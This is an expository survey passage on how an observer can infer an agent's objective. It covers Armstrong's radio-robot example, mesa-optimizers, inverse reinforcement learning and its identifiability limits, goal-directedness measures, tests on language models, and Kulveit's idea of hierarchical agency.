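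*Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* assigns goals to the ventral striatum, strategies to the dorsomedial striatum and single actions to the dorsolateral striatum. Together with the rat results, this would mean that the level handling goals has the longest horizon and the level handling actions the shortest. This match between level and horizon is only suggestive, because the evidence for some of these roles is indirect. An experiment would still have to show that the regions favour different actions in the same situation, and which region's preference the animal follows.

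## A robot that turns on the radio: identifying a system's objective

A rat that stops climbing may have lost a higher-level goal or may give more weight to effort, and we can't tell which from its choices. The same problem can arise with a robot even when its whole program is open to inspection. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes a robot that has to move block A into a storage area. The top level of its program instructs it to grip A. A lower level detects that block B is in the way and calls a subroutine to grip B. This subroutine turns on a radio, then grips B. The robot moves B aside, grips A and puts it into storage.

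The example grew out of a question Dylan Hadfield-Menell, another AI researcher, asked about corporations. Employees do not always act in the shareholders' interests, so a corporation does not perfectly maximise shareholder value. Could someone who knew its behaviour and internal structure still work out that shareholder value was its goal?

### Three programs for one action

Armstrong writes out several versions of the gripping subroutine. Each has a goal, a list of plans, and a loop that runs the plans until the goal is true.

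| Version | Goal | Plans in the list |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | B is gripped | Turning on the radio grips B; closing the gripper grips B |
| Separate goal | B is gripped and "Enjoyment" is true | Turning on the radio makes "Enjoyment" true; closing the gripper grips B |
| Wasteful plan | B is gripped | Turning on the radio and closing the gripper together grip B |

In the first version, the robot tries the radio, finds that B is still not gripped, and then closes the gripper. Perhaps the vibrations once shook B loose. The system's goal is to store A, and it makes one mistake along the way. In the second version, the subroutine has a goal that the levels above it lack.

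The third version depends on the rest of the program. Turning on the radio is a fault if a higher level counts the steps. But if a higher level has a goal of keeping the radio on, the subroutine is doing well, even though the subroutine was never given that goal. A part of the program that reviews the rest may also have left the extra step in because removing it would make too little difference.

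All three produce the same sequence of actions, so watching the robot once isn't enough to tell them apart. Further tests can help. If someone puts B into the gripper beforehand, the first and third versions have nothing left to do, while the second still turns on the radio. If the radio is broken, the first version goes on to grip B, but the third has no plan it can complete. However, a different program could always give the same results. For example, a robot that turns on the radio with B already in its gripper might falsely believe that music keeps the gripper closed.

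Reading the code is not always enough to identify the robot's objective either, because variable names can mislead. If the programmer renames "Enjoyment" as "GripperReady", the second version seems to contain a false belief that music prepares the gripper, although the robot behaves exactly as before. Armstrong therefore asks whether a variable is grounded, meaning that it reliably corresponds to something in the world.

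### Does the caller set the job?

Armstrong replies to Hadfield-Menell that a subroutine's job is to do what the code that calls it needs done. The loop runs suggested plans until B is gripped, so the job of the code that suggests them is to get B gripped. An observer can infer this from the loop without reading the suggesting code. Only after identifying every part's job and estimating the whole system's goal can the observer call a step wasteful.

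The two-room maze is a good test of this rule. Root calls Exit and starts the rest of the journey from wherever Exit ends, so Exit's job is to leave by the door that makes the whole journey shortest. At the illustrative start, Exit does this job badly, although it maximises its own pseudo-reward. Judging its performance as poor seems right, since the programmer introduced Exit only as a step towards the goal.

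The rule is harder to apply when a subroutine has several callers. If the programmer reuses one Exit policy for two different goals, the same code may do its job well for one and badly for the other. The rule also doesn't cover the top level, Root, because nothing calls it, so Root's job has to come from the programmer's intentions or from training. Krueger's cooperating learners had no caller either; a procedure copied some of them and replaced others.

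Armstrong's rule also fails if the parts are people, because it assumes that the parts have no ethical claims of their own. An employee who plays music while moving boxes is not malfunctioning, even if the manager asked only for the boxes to be moved. Where the parts might have ethical claims, Armstrong looks for "meta-preferences", processes that judge or change the rest of the system. If one part of the robot's program keeps recommending the deletion of the "Enjoyment" goal, that is strong evidence that the system's goal is storage alone. A corporation's legal and personnel departments may instead protect tolerable working conditions at some cost to shareholders. Armstrong thinks that several answers can be equally valid if a system has no such processes.

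### Training, behavioural and represented objectives

A trained neural network has no line of code that specifies its goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines terms for such cases. The *base objective* is the training objective. An *optimiser* is a system that searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. If training produces an optimiser, that system is a *mesa-optimizer* and the objective it represents is its *mesa-objective*. The *behavioural objective* is the one that an observer with a perfect method of inference would recover from a system's actions.

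A system can serve a purpose without representing one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do this. Hubinger and colleagues concede that even a bottle cap arguably has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap. That objective describes the cap's behaviour perfectly but doesn't help us predict anything new about it.

In their example of a mismatch, an agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward, and an observer could not tell during training which objective the agent was pursuing. The designer then puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects. If the agent goes to the red objects, its behavioural objective appears to be reaching something red, even though the training objective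 was reaching a door.

This mismatch differs from the one between Root and Exit. A mesa-optimizer is the whole trained agent, not a smaller agent inside it. An agent with a single level can therefore have a represented objective that differs from its training objective. Having several levels also doesn't guarantee that an agent has any represented objective that came from training.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that the training objective is a poor guide to the objective the agent represents. A reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward mostly strengthens whatever leads the robot to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn that a button delivers the reward, but this knowledge alone gives it no motive to press the button. Turner calls an agent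 a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses the reward over completing the task when it can't have both.

Turner answers the objection that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with the reward. In the maze with red doors, that includes reaching doors and reaching red things. Natural selection likewise favoured fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness.

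Some learning algorithms are proven to find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs usually require the agent to keep trying every action, as Dietterich's does. An agent can do this in a small maze, but a robot that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself. Turner later limited the argument to algorithms such as REINFORCE that adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment. It does not cover the simulated bird, because the bird's program represented its reward function explicitly and used it to plan. Paul Christiano agreed in a comment that policies learned from reward probably do not purely optimise anything, but he was sceptical of the particular departures from reward that Turner expects.

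### Whether the last two differ

Hubinger and colleagues expect the represented objective to predict an agent's behaviour in new situations better than the training objective does, because the agent computes its actions from the represented objective. One reply is that the represented objective adds little to the behavioural one. A tree behaves as if it maximised the sunlight on its leaves, and this description is useful for prediction whether or not anything in the tree carries out a search. A network that plays a video game may likewise behave as if it maximised the score without searching through plans.

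A represented objective can also be a poor predictor of behavior. An agent may plan for the highest return using a model of the world that is accurate only in familiar places. The forgetful bird's program, for example, planned only for food, but its faulty model kept the bird in empty corridors, where it hardly ate.

Defenders of the distinction answer that knowing a system's represented objective at least helps engineers find the fault when a prediction fails. In the bird's case, an engineer who knew its reward would suspect the model. The distinction also matters for repairs, because a better memory would free a bird that was looking for food but not one rewarded for staying in empty corridors. The two birds might have the same behavioural objective until someone changed their memory.

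### Inferring rewards from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning runs the usual calculation backwards. Instead of finding the best policy for a given reward function, it looks for a reward function that explains an observed policy. Most methods allow for some mistakes by assuming that the agent chooses better actions more often, but not always:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a)).

Q is the value of action a in state s under the proposed reward function, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. The agent chooses at random when β = 0 and comes closer to always choosing the best action as β grows. A Bayesian method calculates how probable the observed actions are under each reward function, then multiplies this by the probability assigned to that function beforehand.

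The result depends heavily on the assumed planner. An observer of the two-room maze might consider two rewards, one that gives −1 per step until the robot reaches the goal and one that gives −1 per step until it leaves the left room. The observer treats the choice of door as one decision, sets β to 1 and assumes that the robot counts the whole journey. At the illustrative start, the robot would then choose the lower door with a probability of 12% under the first reward and 88% under the second. After five journeys through the lower door, the evidence favours the second reward by about 22,000 to 1. But Dietterich's robot also takes the lower door under the first reward, because Exit counts steps only as far as the door.

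The two explanations give each door the same score:

| Planner | Reward | Lower door | Upper door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only as far as the door | −1 per step until the goal | −3 | −5 |
| Counts the whole journey | −1 per step in the left room only | −3 | −5 |

The scores also agree from every other start in the left room, so no amount of data from that room can distinguish a short-sighted planner with a reward for reaching the goal from a far-sighted one with a reward for leaving. Their behavior beyond the door might distinguish them, since the second robot has no reason to go on to the goal. But the ambiguity returns if a far-sighted robot instead receives a penalty of 1 for each step in the left room and 0.1 for each step in the right one. The total penalty is then 3.6 through the lower door and 5.2 through the upper door, so this robot also leaves by the lower door and continues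 to the goal.

The difference between these rewards would matter to anyone trying to help the robot. Taking it through the upper door would shorten the journey by two steps, which is an improvement if every step until the goal carries the same penalty, but a loss under either of the other two rewards.

### Every reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this result. They describe an agent by a planner p and a reward function R. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, mistakes and biases included, so a pair explains the observed policy π if

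p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always produce π. Seeing the agent in more situations does not help identify its reward function, because the result holds even for an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every state.

Scientists often choose among explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not work here, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

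- The planner ignores its reward function and always produces π, and the reward is always 0.
- The planner maximises immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for the action that the agent in fact takes in each state and 0 for any other.
- The planner minimises immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for the action that the agent takes and 0 for any other.

The second explanation treats the agent as a myopic learner and fits any behaviour, including long-term planning. It would assign the radio robot a reward for turning on the radio at just that moment, and the bottle cap a reward for behaving like a bottle cap.

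In the argument about simplicity, the complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose that the shortest description of π takes 1,000 bits. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any pair that explains π into a description of π. If that instruction takes 20 bits, no pair can be shorter than 980 bits. The absurd pairs need only the description of π and another short instruction, perhaps 1,020 bits in total, so they are close to the minimum. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds little length. We therefore cannot use simplicity even to distinguish an agent that pursues a reward from one that pursues its opposite and gets every decision wrong.

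These results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since an artificial language could give any explanation a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept for human behaviour is longer than the absurd ones because it must include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

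A wrong guess can greatly reduce the return an assistant achieves. The regret of a policy is the difference between its return and the best possible return. For any policy the assistant adopts, some reward function that fits the observations makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. To do better, the assistant needs assumptions about which rewards and plans are reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they cannot come from observation alone. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. The rule that a caller sets a subroutine's job may be one example, though it also uses information about the agent's program, which the theorem leaves out.

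### Assuming that people plan in chunks

In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) assume that people choose among options as well as single actions. A commuter may choose between walking and taking a taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle. A method that assumes full planning could infer that the commuter likes sitting in taxis. The observer sees only the separate actions, so Cundy and Filan's method must sum the probabilities of all the ways options could have produced them.

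Their first test used Dietterich's taxi task with up to five squares that carried no penalty for entering. The method had to identify the correct reward function from about 6.7 million possibilities. The simulated driver had some useful but imperfect options. For instance, it might reach the blue square by taking a familiar route to a neighbouring square and then going west. After five trips, a method that accounted for the options identified the reward much better than one that considered only single actions. The simpler method assigned the true reward a lower probability with each trip.

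Cundy and Filan then gave their method only a range of possible options, with up to three destinations from 16 squares. It still assigned a probability of 0.55 to the true reward, compared with less than 0.03 for the simpler method. The test favoured their method because the simulated driver planned exactly as the method assumed.

The second test used people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The method had to guess which of two articles a player was heading for, so chance would give 50%. Adding options for reaching popular articles, such as the one on the United States, raised the average accuracy from 62% to 66%. The best fit gave players about 150 such options. The 66% accuracy matched an earlier method based on the similarity of the articles' texts but was lower than that of the best method, which used hand-designed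 features.

In the two-room maze, an observer who knew that the robot had to use Exit would no longer find evidence of 22,000 to 1 against an interest in the goal. Exit leads to the lower door whatever the robot's reward beyond it, so the observer could learn nothing about that reward from the path through the left room. A correct assumption about hierarchy can thus prevent a false conclusion without revealing the robot's actual objective. Using such an assumption also takes a lot of computation, because the number of option sequences that could explain a path grows exponentially with the number of places that options can lead to. Cundy and Filan did not expect their method to work for long, realistic behaviour without better techniques.

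### Assuming that preferences change with delay

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds hyperbolic discounting into the planner. It distinguishes a naive agent, which assumes that its later choices will follow its present preferences, from a sophisticated agent, which predicts its own changes of preference. In the paper's example, two people with similar tastes look for lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth foresees this temptation and takes a longer route to the café.

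Suppose the doughnut is worth 5 and the café 10, and a delay of d steps multiplies each value by 1/(1 + d). The café is two steps beyond the shop.

| Alice's position | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps before the shop | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| At the shop | 5.00 | 3.33 |

Beth knows that the short route will end at the shop, so she values it at 1.25. She takes a longer route worth 1.43, which avoids the shop and reaches the café in six steps. An observer who assumed exponential discounting could not explain either path well except as a mistake. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (listed here as a 2024 paper) adds a third type, the resolute agent, which keeps the preferences it had at the start. It proves that if discounting is exponential, all three types behave optimally and therefore alike.

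The method infers tastes, beliefs and the type of discounting together. In one test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. A model that assumed constant preferences inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, because the detour looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this does not establish that most people would agree.

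The problem was harder in another experiment, where the agent might not have known that a noodle shop was closed or that a nearer doughnut shop was open. Both the model and the human judges favoured explanations based on false beliefs or simple tastes over those based on temptation. An observer of the radio robot faces a similar choice between a false belief and a separate goal, and in both cases the answer depends on what the observer assumes the agent knew.

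### How much an objective explains

An observer can ask how well a given objective predicts a system's actions, rather than which objective the system has. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures this with a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The paper follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour.

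Let U be the proposed objective, π the observed policy and n the number of actions available at each step. For each value of β, let π_β be the policy of a noisy maximiser of U, similar to the one in inverse reinforcement learning. Then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))],

where the sum runs over the actions that the system takes. Each term measures how much better the goal predicts an action than random guessing does. The best β is chosen afresh for each system, so an agent need not be skilful to count as goal-directed.

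Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Random guessing has an average log score of −0.69, and the best model of a cheese-seeking mouse has −0.50, a difference of 0.19. For a mouse that always went to the cheese, the difference would be 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Over 20 choices, a difference of 0.19 each adds up to odds of roughly 47 to 1 for the cheese hypothesis over random movement.

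The measure is 0 for random behaviour and for any objective that the system cannot affect. Multiplying all the utilities by 2 does not change it. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores the full 0.69, because consistent avoidance is as unlikely to happen by accident as consistent success.

According to one theorem, if an agent's actions affect a distant result only through an intermediate state, the agent appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the distant result, provided the observer considers every possible utility function over each. MacDermott and colleagues point out that evidence of a goal for next week must therefore also look like evidence of a goal for tomorrow. In the maze, a robot that used the upper door only to reach the goal sooner would also appear to have the goal of using the upper door. An observer can use MEG to detect long-term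 planning before the final result occurs, but not to determine which of the two goals the robot has for its own sake.

Their experiments used a small grid with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The measure fell as the agent acted more randomly. It also fell when the researchers enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of a goal. But the measure stayed high when the program could search for the best-fitting objective itself. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so a goal of reaching just that part explained its behaviour better than the reward the designer had written.

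The choice of what to measure also affects the score. Any agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that applying MEG to a language model's own text would not be very informative. An observer who measures the wrong thing may also miss a goal entirely. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states. This seems too strong for a comparison between stated alternatives. The mouse's score of 0.19 is a fact about its movements and a particular hypothesis, although it does not prove that cheese is its only goal.

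### Tests on language models

Studies of recent language models have used other measures. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability. They define goal-directedness as

(actual return − random return) / (return at full ability − random return).

They estimated full ability by testing each part of a task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an inaccurate instrument. If random towers averaged 15 cm and the model could reach 17 cm by using its full measuring ability, a 16.5 cm tower would score 0.75.

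The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Models often measured the blocks too few times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, but the same models measured more carefully when estimating a height was the whole task. Extra measurements take time and bring no reward until the tower is finished, but the score can't be used to tell why a model skipped them. Instructions meant to motivate the models helped only a little.

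*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural evidence with evidence from inside a model. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, navigate grids shown as text. When a locked door blocked the path, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal, it took the one with a key 67% of the time.

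The useless key raises the same questions as the radio. The model might falsely believe it needs the key, or it might have a separate tendency to collect keys or a harmless habit. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, since keys usually mean progress in games, but the experiment with the key does not test this.

For ordinary grids without keys, they looked for mistaken beliefs directly by training a small classifier to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstruction was blurred, but it usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate picture of the grid.

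This percentage needs some caution because it ranged from 37% in the most maze-like grids to 88% in fairly open ones, where several moves are often equally good and a match is more likely to occur by chance. Changing the internal activity in a single layer also did not change the model's moves. The classifier may have found information that the model contains but does not use in that form. Such evidence therefore gives only limited support for a represented objective, which by definition must affect the choice of actions.

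### Agents made of agents

All these methods look for the objective of one agent. Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, thinks the field lacks a good mathematical theory of hierarchical agency, his term for agents made up of other agents. For example, a state contains citizens, a corporation contains departments, and a person may have conflicting drives. Kulveit counts a group as an agent when treating it as one helps predict what it does, the test Dennett applied to individuals. The interesting cases are those in which both the whole and its parts pass this test.

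Kulveit wants the theory to describe every level with the same kind of mathematical object, so that a corporation and an employee are both agents, with beliefs and goals that may differ. The theory should also allow one level to have goals about another, as when a corporation tries to make its staff more loyal. Existing theories meet only some of these requirements. Game theory usually puts all its players on one level. Mechanism design, the study of how to set rules for self-interested agents, treats the rules and the agents as different kinds of thing. Kulveit finds more promise in active inference, a theory from neuroscience meant to express both perception and action in terms of beliefs.

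Kulveit compares the current situation to the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and diplomats had separate rules of thumb for conflict and cooperation. A theory of hierarchical agency might similarly provide exact terms for how a whole can treat its parts. For example, some people suppress their conflicting desires, while others look for a compromise that serves them all. Kulveit would like to be able to define when a whole is being kind to its parts. He thinks this could be useful for AI systems that have learned several aims in training, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and that may have to help people whose own aims conflict.

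One critic agreed that the question of when a group counts as a single agent needs an answer, but was not convinced that hierarchy is the best way to approach it. The critic proposed that a decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and utilities makes it strictly better than every alternative. This simple test also applies to any group, by treating all its members' decisions as one decision.

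Every member of a group can have an objective even when the group has none. Suppose that two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin. If both toss a coin, each player's decision passes the test, because a player might expect an opponent to anticipate and defeat any fixed choice. The pair's joint decision fails because there is no opponent outside the pair. The expected utility of two tosses is the average over the four possible results, which cannot exceed the utility of the best one, so some fixed pair of choices is always at least as good. If both players choose heads instead, the pair passes the test too, since a utility of 1 for two heads and 0 for anything else would explain its decision.

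The critic called this model extremely simplistic, and it leaves out most of what Kulveit asks for, including how a whole changes its parts over time and how to weigh the parts' objectives against each other. Another objection is to the word "hierarchical". Kulveit wants a theory that uses the same concepts at every level, but a hierarchical theory could describe three levels that do three different jobs without doing this. "Coalitional" might be a better name, because coalitions often contain smaller coalitions of the same kind.
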